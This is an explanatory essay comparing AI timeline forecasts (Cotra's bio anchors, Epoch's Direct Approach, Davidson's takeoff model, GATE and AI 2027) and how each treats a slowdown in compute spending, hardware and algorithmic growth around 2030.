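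A higher compute requirement also delays the forecast date more once spending has levelled off. If algorithms halve the requirement every three years, an additional order of magnitude delays the date by 2.7 years before spending reaches its ceiling and by more than four years afterwards. The medium-horizon anchor, at the centre of the distribution, becomes affordable a few years after spending levels off.

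### The Direct Approach puts the break at about 2030

Epoch AI's Direct Approach model has the same kind of ceilings but reaches them sooner. Epoch AI published the model in 2023 as a tool that let readers change the inputs, and disabled the interactive part in 2024.

Most of the model's inputs are ranges. The program draws a value from each range, uses these values to project spending, hardware and algorithms, and repeats this many times. The probability of transformative AI by a given year is the share of simulations in which effective compute exceeds the requirement by that year.

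The model starts with a training run costing $61 million in 2023. Spending then grows by 146% to 246% a year (an 80% interval), roughly tripling each year at the middle of the range. It is capped at a share of gross world product between 0.0137% and 1.46%, with a median of 0.14%. World output was about $117 trillion in 2023, so the median cap was $165 billion that year, and it rises with the economy by about 2% a year.

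With all these inputs at their central values, spending without the taper would meet the ceiling around the middle of 2030, at about $190 billion. The bend is much sharper than Cotra's because spending grows much faster before it. Spending grows 2.2x in the year before the crossing, 1.5x in the year after it, 1.1x in the next, and then only as fast as the economy. Because growth is so fast, the height of the ceiling also has little effect on when it binds. The ceiling binds around 2028 at the low end of Epoch AI's range and around 2033 at the high end, which is 100 times higher.

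The growth rate matters much more. Epoch AI first based it on the trend for the very largest training runs, which gave 34% to 91% a year. In October 2023 Epoch AI switched to the trend for all significant training runs, which gave the present values. At the centre of the old range, spending would have reached the median ceiling around 2040, so the change of data moved the point at which spending levels off by ten years.

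The other drivers reach their limits later. The median limit on algorithmic progress is about 5 OOMs above the 2023 level, which researchers would reach around 2040 at the median rate of progress. Gains from specialising chips for AI stop at a factor of 250. In the model, longer chip lifetimes partly offset a hardware slowdown. Owners replace chips after three years when chips improve by 30% a year, but would keep them for twelve if chips stopped improving. Each chip would then perform four times as many operations over its life, so a dollar would buy more FLOP even without better chips.

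The model gives a 57% probability of transformative AI by 2030, 85% by 2050 and 91% by 2100. Its median is 2029, when the central spending path has reached about $37 billion and has barely begun to level off. The slowdown therefore has almost no effect on the median, but it pushes the later percentiles further out, with the 90th percentile in 2084. The median comes just before the spending ceiling, whereas in Cotra's model it comes after.

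Epoch AI does not present these figures as its overall view. It also warns that extrapolative models can overstate the chance of very long timelines because they leave out the economic processes behind investment.

### The test with forecasters' inputs

Hadshar's comparison shows how much Cotra's result depends on growth after 2025. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), 169 people answered forecasting questions about catastrophic risks. Eighty were superforecasters, people with a strong record of accurate predictions, and the others were experts on existential risk or related topics. Three questions resembled inputs to Cotra's model, and 31 or 32 superforecasters answered each.

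Hadshar took the superforecasters' median answers, derived growth rates from the forecasts for different years, and put them into Cotra's model. She kept Cotra's compute requirement. She also ran an aggressive version, using the ends of the forecasters' ranges that bring transformative AI forward, and a conservative version, using the ends that push it back.

| | Cotra | XPT median | XPT aggressive | XPT conservative |
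|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLOP per dollar | $4\times10^{17}$ (2020 report), $3.8\times10^{18}$ (2022 update) | $7\times10^{17}$ | $1.5\times10^{18}$ | $3.6\times10^{17}$ |
| Halving time of compute prices | 2.5 years | 4.1 years | 2.6 years | 7.5 years |
| Cost of the largest run | $1 billion | $35 million | $70 million | $10 million |
| Doubling time of spending | 2.5 years | 8.4 years | 6.7 years | 11.2 years |
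| Halving time of the compute requirement | 2–3.5 years | 1.6 years | 1.5 years | 3.4 years |
| Probability by 2030 | 8% | 3% | 6% | 1% |
| Probability by 2050 | 46% | 20% | 32% | 7% |
| Probability by 2100 | 78% | 60% | 71% | 31% |
| Median year | 2050 | about 2090 | about 2065 | after 2100 |

The tournament's price and spending values are for 2024, and Cotra's are for 2025. With the median inputs, the model gives a probability of about 35% by 2070.

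The doubling time of spending accounts for more of the difference between the superforecasters' and Cotra's forecasts than any other input. At the superforecasters' 8.4 years, spending would not reach 1% of GDP until late in the next century, so the ceiling that shapes Cotra's forecast has no effect. Their answers imply that the largest training run in 2050 would cost about $300 million, against about $500 billion on Cotra's path. This spending gap is a little over 3 orders of magnitude, with somewhat less than half coming from the lower starting value and the rest from slower growth. Cheaper hardware in Cotra's model adds about one more order of magnitude to the difference.

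Faster algorithmic progress did little to offset this. With the requirement halving every 1.6 years, researchers reach Cotra's limits between about 2036 and 2052, and after that the halving speed no longer matters. This probably also explains why the model's output barely changed when Hadshar slowed the forecasters' rate by a factor of 1.7 to correct for their having answered a question about image classifiers.

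Hadshar gives several reasons to be cautious when comparing the inputs. The tournament asked for a chip's retail price, while Cotra allowed for the discounts that large buyers get. Cotra also counted unpublished training runs, which forecasters may have overlooked. Many forecasters applied a modest multiplier to current costs, while Cotra started from what a company could afford.

The forecasters' starting value for spending was too low. The median superforecaster expected the largest training run of 2024 to cost $35 million, but Epoch AI's figure for the largest run of 2023 is already $61 million. The growth rates are harder to judge, because Hadshar inferred them from forecasts for 2024 and 2050, and the 2024 forecast was wrong.

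In a survey at the end of the tournament, the superforecasters' own median probability of transformative AI by 2070 was 3.75%, much lower than the 35%. The survey's definition required the world economy to grow by more than 15% in a single year. Slower growth in compute explains only part of the gap between their forecast and Cotra's. The rest must come from other differences, such as a higher estimate of the compute required or doubts that enough compute would produce transformative AI.

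### One number for a trend of fifty years

Cotra gives her compute requirement as a distribution spanning more than 20 orders of magnitude, but she uses single numbers for growth rates. Barnett objected to this in *A comment on Ajeya Cotra’s draft report on AI timelines*. He considers the forecast too narrow because the final dates don't reflect uncertainty about how fast chips will improve or how much companies will spend. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research made the same criticism of her values for compute prices and algorithms, and Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) agrees that distributions might have exposed how much the forecast depended on those values.

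A commenter on Barnett's post pointed out that more uncertainty about growth makes both very early and very late dates more likely, and so should raise the probability of transformative AI by 2030. Barnett's revision still moves the dates later because he also thinks Cotra's central value for hardware is too optimistic.

Cotra had three reasons for a doubling time of 2.5 years. From 2008 to 2018, price-performance had doubled only every three to four years, which might reflect diminishing returns in chipmaking. But the faster trend before that had lasted much longer and had continued through changes in the underlying technology. And Nvidia's A100 chip of 2020 improved on its predecessor enough to suggest a doubling time of 2 to 2.5 years.

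Barnett finds the last two reasons weak. He expects price-performance to keep doubling every three to four years, or more slowly as chips approach physical limits, and gives only a 20% chance of a lasting return to a faster trend. If the doubling time were 3.5 years, the median of the medium-horizon anchor would come within reach about five years later than in the table above, and price-performance would not reach its ceiling until the end of the century.

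Another commenter replied that general computing prices are the wrong measure, because chips designed for AI can improve faster for a time. This objection has held up so far, since Epoch AI's later estimate of 1.35x growth a year implies doubling every 2.3 years.

A commenter from the semiconductor industry also points out a problem with the long middle phase of Cotra's model, in which spending has levelled off but chips keep getting cheaper. The cost of a leading chip factory doubles about every four years, while the world economy takes about 25 years to double. If both trends continued, a single factory would cost as much as the world produces in a year by about 2080. Investment in factories must therefore slow at some point. The commenter argues that if rising investment has been driving the gains, the doubling time for price-performance could lengthen from 3.5 years to about 20.

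If price-performance doubled only every twenty years, the cost per FLOP in Cotra's model would fall by about half an OOM between 2042 and 2078, compared with more than 4 OOMs at her rate. Price-performance would still be far below its ceiling in 2100, and training compute would grow by only about 7% a year once spending had levelled off.

Others in the discussion were less pessimistic. They argued that factories have become more productive as they have become more expensive, so the cost of each chip has not risen much. They also suggested that the industry might build smaller, cheaper factories if it could not finance larger ones. The first commenter answered that smaller factories produce less per dollar. Neither side offered data on how much less, and the size of any slowdown in price-performance depends on that.

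### Does the model only restate Moore's law?

Nostalgebraist, a pseudonymous blogger, made a more general objection: Cotra's model is little more than the assumption that Moore's law continues. Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, but people often use the name loosely for the steady fall in the price of computing. If that fall continues, Nostalgebraist argued, developers will eventually be able to afford even the evolution anchor, and the comparisons with brains add little.

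One test of the objection is to freeze price-performance at its 2025 level and leave the rest of the model unchanged. The largest run would then use about $10^{30}$ FLOP by 2100. It would still reach the lifetime anchor around 2030, but would reach the short-horizon and genome anchors only around 2100. It would fall about 1.5 OOMs short of the medium-horizon anchor, which has the largest weight. Most of the 78% probability by 2100 therefore does depend on cheaper chips.

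The objection is weaker for the years up to 2050. On Cotra's path, spending adds 2.7 orders of magnitude between 2025 and 2050, hardware price-performance adds 3, and algorithms add 2 or more. From 2050 to the end of the century, spending adds only 0.6 and hardware price-performance adds 3.4, so the forecast depends more on hardware the further it runs.

A common defence of the method has the same weakness. Karnofsky, in *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, agrees with most of the criticisms he has heard but still finds the method useful because it gives an upper bound on how far away transformative AI is likely to be. Barnett points out that developers can afford very large amounts of compute by 2100 mainly because Cotra assumes fast hardware progress. Under the conservative assumptions in her own sensitivity analysis, they do not come close to affording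 the compute of evolution this century. A bound based on the high anchors therefore depends on uncertain assumptions about chips.

Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, answered Nostalgebraist in 2026. He argued that continued hardware progress is one of many background assumptions, like the assumption that no meteor hits the Earth first, and that the model is useful because it calculates a date from them. He also thinks AI is on track to match human abilities before Moore's law breaks down, so the assumption turned out not to matter much. He agrees with Nostalgebraist that an apparently complicated model can depend on one or two roughly estimated numbers. The number that mattered most was the rate of algorithmic progress, which has been much faster than Cotra assumed.

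The comparison with a meteor understates the role of hardware. A meteor would end the forecast, but different rates of hardware progress give different dates, and price-performance accounts for about half the growth in Cotra's model by 2100. Alexander's other argument is stronger, but it holds only if developers can meet the compute requirement in the next few years. If the requirement is closer to the centre of Cotra's distribution, they will need several more orders of magnitude of compute after 2030, and once spending levels off, most of the growth in training compute will have to come from cheaper chips.

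## How do economic takeoff models make compute growth depend on AI's own returns?

Economic takeoff models use equations for investment, research and production in place of Cotra's schedules for spending, chips and algorithms, which don't depend on what AI earns. In these models, AI that automates part of the economy raises output and speeds up research, which increases the compute available for the next training run. AI's own returns can therefore make up for part of a slowdown in compute growth after 2030.

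The most detailed published example is the Full Takeoff Model. Tom Davidson of Open Philanthropy designed it as an extension of Cotra's model, and Epoch AI programmed it. In *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, Davidson (2023) asks how long it would take to get from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that could automate all of them. He weights each task by what people earned from it in 2020. "Readily" means organisations could make the necessary changes within a year and would profit from doing so. He defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can perform practically all cognitive tasks.

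Like Cotra, Davidson expresses the difficulty of each milestone as a compute requirement. His best guess is that AGI needs $10^{36}$ FLOP with 2020 algorithms, and that AI able to do 20% of tasks needs $10^{32}$. He calls this 4 OOM difference the effective FLOP gap, and considers anything from 1 to 8 OOMs plausible. Differences in brain size and ability among people and animals suggest about 2 OOMs, while the spread in difficulty among language benchmarks suggests about 5. The size of the gap determines how early AI starts to affect its own development.

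### Spending before and after the wake-up

When Davidson wrote, companies were investing tens of billions of dollars a year in AI. He thought even AI well short of AGI could add tens of trillions of dollars a year to world output, so he expected governments, technology companies and investors to "wake up" to this at some point and spend much more. In his model, this wake-up happens when AI can readily automate 6% of cognitive tasks.

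In the Full Takeoff Model, developers scale up quickly until 2030 even without a wake-up. The full *Takeoff speeds report* has the cost of the largest training run rising from about $10 million for Google's PaLM in 2022 to $4 billion in 2030, or 2.1x a year. If the wake-up has not come by then, spending on the largest run grows only as fast as the world's spending on compute. The model therefore slows spending growth in 2030 only if AI has not yet impressed investors.

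After the wake-up, two things drive spending on the largest run. World spending on compute grows by 1.25x a year, and the share of the world's compute that goes to the largest run grows by about 2.1x. Together they give 2.6x a year. (Davidson states continuous growth rates, 22% and 75%, which these factors convert. His summary also says that the share roughly triples each year, but his totals follow from the lower rate.)

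The figure for world spending is a judgement about how fast the chip industry can expand when funding is not a constraint. The *Takeoff speeds report* compares four weak pieces of evidence. Semiconductor revenue had grown by 6% to 18% a year, and the chipmaker TSMC's revenue by 14% to 29%. Most countries in the Second World War raised munitions output by 20% to 45% a year. A chip factory takes two to five years to build, and doubling the number of factories in that time would imply growth of 14% to 35% a year. Davidson would be surprised by a rate below 10% or above 40%.

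Davidson assumes that the largest run can use at most 10% of the computation that the world's chips could perform in a year, for example 30% of them for four months. In 2022 the largest run was 3 to 4 OOMs below that ceiling, and he expected 1 to 2 OOMs of room to remain by 2030. If the largest run's share grows 2.1x a year, each OOM of room lasts about three years. Once the largest run reaches the ceiling, spending on it can grow only as fast as world spending, so its growth slows from 2.6x to 1.25x a year.

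This slower growth continues until the world spends 10% of its output on compute, which would put the largest run at 1% of world output. Davidson chose 10% by starting from the 60% or so of output that currently goes to wages and allowing for the other costs of running AI. He puts Cotra's ceiling for the largest run at 0.25% of world output. In most of his simulations, AGI arrives before spending reaches his own ceiling.

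At these rates, if the wake-up comes in 2030, with a $4 billion run and 1 OOM of room, the largest run would cost about $80 billion in 2033 and $360 billion in 2040, and would reach 1% of world output in the late 2040s. On Cotra's path, a run costs $144 billion in 2040 and the cost levels off a few years later, whereas Davidson assumes only that growth slows.

Developers have moved along the early part of this path faster than Davidson expected. In Epoch AI's figures for 2025, a frontier run uses 2.5% of AI capacity for about two months, or 0.4% of a year's output. That is about 1.4 OOMs below Davidson's ceiling, the gap he expected in 2030. World spending has also grown faster than he expected. The largest cloud companies' capital expenditure has grown about 1.5x a year since GPT-4, though this includes buildings and power as well as chips.

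### Progress in chips and algorithms as a result of research

Cotra extrapolated the price of computing directly. Davidson instead uses a semi-endogenous growth model, which economists use to describe how research effort turns into better technology with diminishing returns. If $R$ is all the research that people have done so far, then

$$\text{price-performance}\propto R^{\,r},$$

so each doubling of cumulative research doubles price-performance $r$ times. Returns diminish because each doubling takes twice as much research as the one before.

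The *Takeoff speeds report* estimates $r$ by dividing the growth of price-performance by the growth of cumulative research. This gives 7.1 for 1970 to 2008 and 4.3 for 2008 to 2018. Davidson uses 5.2, which comes from data on graphics processors from 2006 to 2022. He also makes $r$ fall towards zero as chips approach physical limits, so each doubling of price-performance requires a larger proportional increase in cumulative research than the last.

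Real research spending on semiconductors had been growing by only 4% to 5% a year. Davidson assumes that it grows at a continuous rate of 17% after the wake-up, a little faster than American defence research spending grew in the 1950s and about as fast as research spending has grown in recent years at Nvidia and the chip-equipment maker ASML. If cumulative research also grew at 17%, price-performance would grow 5.2 times as fast, at a continuous rate of $5.2\times17\%=88\%$, or 2.4x a year.

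Price-performance responds slowly to faster growth in research spending, because new spending adds to a large stock of past research. When spending growth rises from 5% to 17%, price-performance improves by 1.3x a year at first, by about 1.55x a year after five years and by 1.7x a year after eight. Davidson suspects that this response is too slow, since investors might double research budgets at once, but he also doubts that the field could use so much money productively.

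Research spending also has a ceiling, which the full report sets at 3% of world output and the summary at 1%. The 3% ceiling is about $2.5 trillion a year, 35 times the level at the time, and spending would reach it in about twenty years if it grew 17% a year. After that, research grows only with the economy. If the economy grew 3% a year and $r$ stayed at 5.2, price-performance would double every four and a half years at best, and more slowly as chips neared physical limits.

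This partly answers the objection from the semiconductor industry that chips in Cotra's model keep getting cheaper after the industry's funding stops growing. In the Full Takeoff Model, a slowdown in research spending also slows improvement in chips. The model implies that price-performance was already improving more slowly during the 2020s, because cumulative research had been growing more slowly than in earlier decades. This result depends on which research is counted, since spending on chips designed specifically for AI was growing faster than semiconductor research as a whole.

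The evidence for algorithms is thinner. Image classifiers had become more efficient at a continuous rate of 52% a year, while research in computer vision, measured roughly by the number of people writing papers and their salaries, grew by 20%. That gives an $r$ of about 2.5. Davidson halved it to 1.25 because Cotra had assumed that algorithms for transformative AI would improve about half as fast as image classifiers. He expects research spending to grow by 25% a year after the wake-up, so algorithms improve by about 1.37x a year. With $r=2.5$, AGI would come about three years earlier.

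Davidson estimates that effective compute in the largest run grows by 0.7 OOMs a year after the wake-up, and by 0.4 a year once the run reaches its maximum share of world compute. At these rates, crossing a gap of 4 OOMs would take about eight years. In the full model, which includes more bottlenecks, it takes about twelve. Neither figure includes any help from AI.

### How automation can offset slower spending

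The Full Takeoff Model moves forward in small time steps. At each step, the effective compute in the largest training run determines which tasks AI can do. According to the *Description of the Full Takeoff Model*, three production functions calculate the output of goods and services, hardware research and software research from the available labour, capital, compute and automation. These outputs determine the capital, chips and algorithms for the next step, and thus the effective compute of its largest training run.

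The simplest version of the equation for research, from the *Takeoff speeds report*, is

$$I=L^{1-f}\,C^{f},$$

where $I$ is the research done in a year, $L$ is the number of human researchers, $C$ is the effective compute that runs AI researchers and $f$ is the share of tasks that AI has automated. If $f$ is zero, research grows only as fast as the number of researchers. As $f$ rises, it grows more like effective compute, which grows much faster. AI needs enough compute to replace the people doing a task before the model counts the task as automated, but in most simulations the training requirement is harder to meet.

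An example shows how this can compensate for slower spending. Suppose price-performance grows at its recent continuous rate of 25% a year, and human research effort in software also grows at 25%. Before the share of compute reaches its ceiling, spending grows at 97%, and algorithms improve at 31% without automation. Effective compute therefore grows at 153%, or 0.67 OOMs a year. Once spending growth falls to 22%, effective compute grows at 78%, or 0.34 OOMs a year.

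If AI now does a share $f$ of software research, and $p$ is the growth rate of physical compute, the rate of algorithmic progress $w$ settles where

$$w = 1.25\,\bigl[\,0.25\,(1-f) + f\,(p+w)\,\bigr].$$

Here $w$ appears on both sides because better algorithms let developers run more AI researchers on the same chips. With spending growth of 22%, $p$ is 47%. If spending plateaus and grows only with the economy at 3%, $p$ is 28%. Adding $p$ to $w$ gives the growth of effective compute:

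| Share of software research that AI has automated | OOMs a year if spending grows at 22% | OOMs a year if spending plateaus |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.34 | 0.26 |
| 20% | 0.42 | 0.31 |
| 40% | 0.57 | 0.41 |
| 50% | 0.73 | 0.51 |
| 60% | 1.03 | 0.70 |

Automating 47% of software research would restore the 0.67 OOMs a year that developers had before the ceiling. After a plateau, restoring that rate would take 59% automation. Above 80% automation, the equation has no stable solution and progress keeps accelerating, although forecasters disagree about whether this could happen in practice without many more chips.

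The table overstates the effect for two reasons. Growth rates take years to settle, because progress depends on the whole stock of past research. The equation also lets plentiful AI labour substitute for scarce human labour more easily than Davidson thinks is realistic. The full model makes the remaining human tasks a stronger bottleneck and reserves a fixed share of software research for experiment compute, which AI researchers cannot replace by thinking more.

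However, the example leaves out two other channels. First, AI automates hardware research, where each doubling of cumulative research brings many more doublings of output. This channel works more slowly, since manufacturers may have to upgrade factories before a better design reaches developers. Second, AI raises world output, which increases the money available for compute. Davidson estimates that automating 20% of tasks would raise world output by a factor of 1.2 to 2, and automating half would raise it by a factor of 2 to 8. If world output doubled over five years, spending on compute would grow by an additional 14% a year without taking a larger share of the economy.

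The *Takeoff speeds report* estimates that, before accounting for bottlenecks, automation matters as much as rising human investment once AI automates about 25% of tasks for chips and algorithms and about 45% for spending. In the best-guess simulation, crossing the gap takes five years with automation instead of twelve.

### How far the feedback moves the date

With Cotra's distribution for the compute requirement, the median year for AGI in Davidson's 10,000 simulations is 2043, though the *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* gives 2045. Davidson lists Cotra's median as 2053, about a year later than her published figures. He attributes about six years of the difference between the two models to AI speeding up research and raising output, and about two to faster growth in spending on the largest run. Letting a less capable AI make up for its weaker training by thinking for longer brings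 his best-guess date forward by another five years.

Davidson's model brings the date forward by more when the compute requirement is higher. At $10^{33}$ FLOP the date moves from 2043 in Cotra's model to 2038 in Davidson's, at $10^{36}$ from 2050 to 2044, and at $10^{39}$ from 2062 to 2050. (Davidson's table gives the last shift as eight years, although the dates differ by twelve.) The dates understate the difference between the models because Davidson's forecasts a slightly different milestone that is more demanding.

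If AGI requires a lot of compute, AI has more time to contribute before AGI arrives. A wider gap between the compute needed for 20% and 100% automation also gives AI more time to contribute, so it makes takeoff slower but AGI arrive earlier. If the AGI requirement stays the same, AI able to do a fifth of all tasks then needs less compute, so developers build it earlier and benefit from it for longer.

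Yet most of the acceleration comes very late. The simulations give these median doubling times, in years:

| Time before AI can automate all cognitive tasks | Price-performance | Algorithms | World output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 3.1 | 2.9 | 21.1 |
| 5 years | 2.7 | 2.4 | 8.4 |
| 2 years | 1.2 | 1.2 | 2.4 |
| 1 year | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.7 |

In Davidson's model, chips and algorithms improve no faster ten years before full automation than they did when he wrote. If compute growth slowed in 2030 and AGI was still more than a decade away, the feedback would do little to offset the slowdown in the early 2030s. It could shorten the delay considerably later, but only after developers had made much of the remaining progress at the slower pace.

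The model's assumptions about deployment probably make the feedback too strong. It has no delay between developing AI and using it, and workers replaced by AI move to other tasks immediately. Davidson expects these delays to be shorter in AI research and chipmaking than elsewhere, because companies there face fewer regulations and no wary customers. Even so, he thinks takeoff would probably last about 30% longer than in his simulations. The model also leaves out data, which may take time to collect.

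Among the inputs Davidson tested, the compute requirement and the width of the gap had the largest effect on the length of takeoff, followed by how well researchers can work in parallel and the returns to software research. Investment growth was not among the seven most important inputs for takeoff length, but dates are more sensitive to growth in the years before takeoff. Dates are also very sensitive to the compute requirement. When Davidson lowered its median to about $10^{31}$ FLOP, the median date moved from 2043 to 2033.

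### The re-run with measured growth rates

In 2025 John Crox compared the model's inputs with Epoch AI's measurements. Astral Codex Ten reports that Cotra and Davidson had expected effective compute to grow 3.6x a year, but it had been growing 10.7x, with 3.6x from training compute and 3.0x from algorithms. Their estimates of spending and price-performance were close, but they left out the growing length of training runs and assumed that algorithms improved only 1.3x a year.

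The 3.6x figure for the two forecasts looks too high. Cotra's inputs from 2025 onwards give 1.86x for training compute and between 1.2x and 1.4x for algorithms, which multiply to between 2.3x and 2.6x. The default settings of Davidson's model also gave about 2.5x before the wake-up. The measured growth of training compute alone is also 3.6x, which may be a coincidence. The conclusion about algorithms holds either way, because on a logarithmic scale they account for about three quarters of the error if the forecast was 3.6x and more than half if it was 2.5x.

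Astral Codex Ten adds that the model's date moves from 2043 to 2030 with Epoch AI's numbers. Faster growth alone cannot explain a shift that large. The largest training run of 2022 used about $3\times10^{24}$ FLOP, 11.5 orders of magnitude (OOMs) short of Davidson's requirement of $10^{36}$. At 10.7x (1.03 OOMs) a year, developers would reach that requirement in about eleven years, in 2033. When Crox ran the model with only the new growth rates, the result was late 2034.

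The rest of the shift comes from a lower compute requirement. Crox assumed that AI systems of late 2024 could already automate about 2.5% of AI research tasks. Davidson's model has a gap of about 6 OOMs between 1% and full automation, so this assumption puts the requirement for full automation at about $2\times10^{32}$ FLOP, nearly 4 OOMs below the original. Crox chose 2.5% by judgement, supported by tests of AI agents on research and programming tasks, and considered anything from 1% to 10% possible. With both changes, the model gives late 2028. His figure of 2030 is an average over several scenarios. He compares it with 2040, the date from the model's default settings, while the median of Davidson's simulations is 2043.

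Crox also included a slowdown, because he thought that by about 2030 the data centres for one more generation of models would cost close to $1 trillion. In his central scenario, the slowdown starts in 2025. Growth in training compute falls from about 4x a year to 2.75x in 2028 and 2.5x in 2030, and algorithmic progress slows at half that rate. The scenario, which he calculated outside the economic model, still reaches full automation in 2028, after most of the slowdown has happened.

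In his conservative scenario, training compute grows by only 1.5x a year in the early 2030s, algorithms improve by 1.5x a year throughout, and the requirement is $10^{35}$ FLOP. Full automation comes around 2035 or 2036. The two scenarios differ in several inputs, so the delay of seven or eight years is not due to the slowdown alone.

### Investment as a choice

The Full Takeoff Model makes compute growth depend only partly on AI's returns. Output, chips and algorithms respond to automation, but after the wake-up, investment grows on the same schedule regardless of how much investors would earn. Davidson calls his assumptions about investment before and after the wake-up "hacky" and lists the lack of investor incentives among the model's limitations.

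Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) is an integrated assessment model, a type that economists developed to study climate change and that links a physical or technical process to the whole economy. GATE combines a compute-based model of AI development, a description of how AI automates tasks, and a semi-endogenous growth model in which investment is determined within the model and subject to adjustment costs. Readers can change its inputs and test policies in an online version.

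With endogenous investment, a decision-maker inside the model weighs the income that another dollar's worth of chips or factories would bring against the consumption or other investment it would replace. Adjustment costs make rapid expansion more expensive than gradual expansion. In a common textbook version, adding $I$ dollars' worth of chips to a stock of $K$ costs

$$I+\frac{\varphi}{2}\,\frac{I^2}{K},$$

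where $\varphi$ sets how expensive haste is. If $q$ is the present value of what one more dollar's worth of chips will earn over its life, the investor expands until the last dollar's worth costs exactly $q$, which happens at

$$\frac{I}{K}=\frac{q-1}{\varphi}.$$

The growth of the stock is this rate minus the rate at which old chips wear out.

Suppose $\varphi$ is 2 and a quarter of the chips wear out each year. If each dollar's worth of chips will earn $5, the investor adds twice the existing stock in a year, and the stock grows to 2.75 times its starting size. If each dollar's worth will earn $3, the stock grows to 1.75 times its starting size, and at $1.50 it doesn't grow. The modeller doesn't set a date for the slowdown. Compute growth slows when additional chips will earn less, for example because developers have already automated the tasks that suit AI best, and it picks up again if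 a better model makes new tasks profitable.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI researcher who reviewed GATE for Epoch AI, thought its main strength was that it better describes how AI automation earns money and how investors put that money into more chip factories. He found it less clear how GATE handles the questions he regards as most important for takeoff, including how the returns to software research fall as algorithms approach their limits and how much better AI becomes at research with more training compute. If GATE's assumptions about these are too optimistic, it also overstates the returns that drive investment.

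Assuming a forward-looking investor also creates a problem that Davidson's wake-up avoids. An investor who knows that AI can eventually add tens of trillions of dollars a year to output has no reason to wait for AI to automate 6% of tasks. The best plan is to spend very large sums immediately, and only adjustment costs prevent the whole expansion from happening at once. In the example, halving $\varphi$ doubles the rate at which the investor adds chips. The optimal investment in such a model can therefore be far higher in the first years than what companies actually invest.

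Real investors do not know what AI will earn. If an investor in the example sees a one in four chance that a dollar's worth of chips will earn $5 and a three in four chance that it will earn only $1, the expected value is $2. The stock of chips then grows by 1.25x a year instead of 2.75x. Long lead times reduce growth further, because income that starts years from now is worth less today. Developers may also struggle to borrow enough, or lose part of the gains to customers and competitors.

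These frictions change the timing of growth as well as its level. An investor who is certain of the outcome invests heavily at the start, so growth is fastest early and slows as returns diminish. Investors who wait for evidence expand step by step, and their spending can accelerate later if AI earns more than they expected. With its median inputs, GATE puts AGI in 2034, which leaves only a few years after 2030 for slower growth to affect that date. If investors hold back more than GATE's adjustment costs allow for, more of the compute that AGI requires would have to come in the 2030s.

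## How do AI 2027 and its successor models project compute?

The AI Futures Project's models also contain a feedback loop, but it involves research and not money. Better AI speeds up the search for better algorithms, while the number of chips follows a schedule the forecasters set in advance. Compute growth slows in these models only if the forecasters include a slowdown in that schedule.

The first compute schedule accompanied *AI 2027* in April 2025. In that scenario, the fictional company OpenBrain automates coding in early 2027 and by the end of the year has superintelligence, meaning AI much better than the best humans at every cognitive task. Daniel Kokotajlo led the project, Eli Lifland worked on the forecasts of AI progress, and Romeo Dean wrote the compute forecast.

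### The compute forecast of April 2025

AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025) projects that the world's stock of AI chips will grow 2.25x a year, from 10 million H100-equivalents in March 2025 to 100 million at the end of 2027. This growth combines a 1.35x annual increase in performance per unit of chip area with a 1.65x annual increase in the area produced. The leading company's share of the stock also grows about 1.5x a year, from about 5% at the end of 2024 to between 15% and 20% at the end of 2027, so its compute grows 3.4x a year.

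This part of the forecast has held up well so far. Dean estimated that OpenAI had about 460,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2024. Growth of 3.4x would have given it 1.6 million a year later, close to Epoch AI's estimate of 1.7 million. For 2026, Dean expected $600 billion of spending on AI data centres worldwide, and the largest cloud companies alone planned to invest nearly $700 billion in AI. Dean also expected a training run of $4\times10^{27}$ FLOP, eight times the size of the largest known run, to finish by February 2026, but developers now publish too little for outsiders to tell whether anyone has done it.

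Dean expects growth in AI chip production to slow after 2027, from 1.65x a year to around 1.25x. AI chips used about 3% of the capacity of TSMC's most advanced production lines in 2023, so their production could grow quickly by taking capacity from phone and computer chips. If production doubled every year, AI chips would use up to 40% of that capacity by 2027, even without new factories. Production could then grow by at most another factor of 2.5 before AI chips filled every line, and TSMC adds only about 15% to its capacity each year. With production growing 1.25x a year and chips improving at the same rate as before, the total performance of each year's output would grow by about 1.7x.

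The forecast's best-known figure, the 435 GW by 2030 that Europe 2031 revised downwards, does not seem to include this break. Dean's figure for 2027 is 62 GW, so reaching 435 GW by 2030 would require power to grow 1.9x a year for three more years, about the rate Dean projects for 2025 to 2027. With 1.25x growth in chip production, the world's stock would reach roughly 660 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2030. These would need between 180 and 240 GW, depending on whether yearly gains in energy efficiency apply to all chips or only new ones. That is about half the published figure.

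### A slowdown that came too late to matter

The timeline forecast that accompanied *AI 2027* projected METR's time horizon forward and estimated how long a task an AI must manage to count as a *superhuman coder*. It defined this as an AI as productive as a company's whole coding staff would be if every coder were as good as the best, worked 30 times as fast and had 30 copies.

Lifland explains in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, that they did not project the time horizon by date. They treated it as a function of effective compute, because the inputs to AI progress may grow faster or slower than they have so far. Without a lot of automation, he expects both compute and the number of researchers to slow down "quite a lot in a few years". Investment cannot keep rising at this rate, and neither can hiring. (He recalls that Anthropic has been roughly tripling its research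 staff each year.)

In the AI 2027 scenario, compute growth slows only slightly, since the story covers just two years before automation takes over. The timelines model covered a longer period and included a break in the trend. One of its authors, replying to a critic, said he expected both compute scaling and algorithmic progress to slow around 2029, when developers could no longer keep up the growth in investment and researchers.

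That break did not affect the model's central dates, which fall before 2029. With median parameters, the version based on time horizons gave a superhuman coder in January 2027 or September 2028, depending on how the time horizon grows. The break affected only slower simulations, spreading their arrival dates over many more years. This keeps the most likely year before the break, which helps explain why that year stayed at 2027 or 2028 when the critic changed the starting time horizon, although the medians ranged from 2027 to 2035.

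The two central dates differ because of an assumption about how AI's time horizon grows, which critics attacked more than any other. In the exponential version, every doubling of the time horizon takes the same amount of progress in effective compute, measured in OOMs. In the *superexponential* version, each doubling takes less than the one before. Lifland argues for the superexponential version on the grounds that AI will eventually be better than humans at tasks of any length, so its time horizon must become infinite at some point, which an exponential curve never does. He also thinks that going from tasks of a hundred years to tasks of five hundred takes fewer new skills than going from one minute to five. The April 2025 model put 45% of the weight on each version and 10% on growth slower than exponential.

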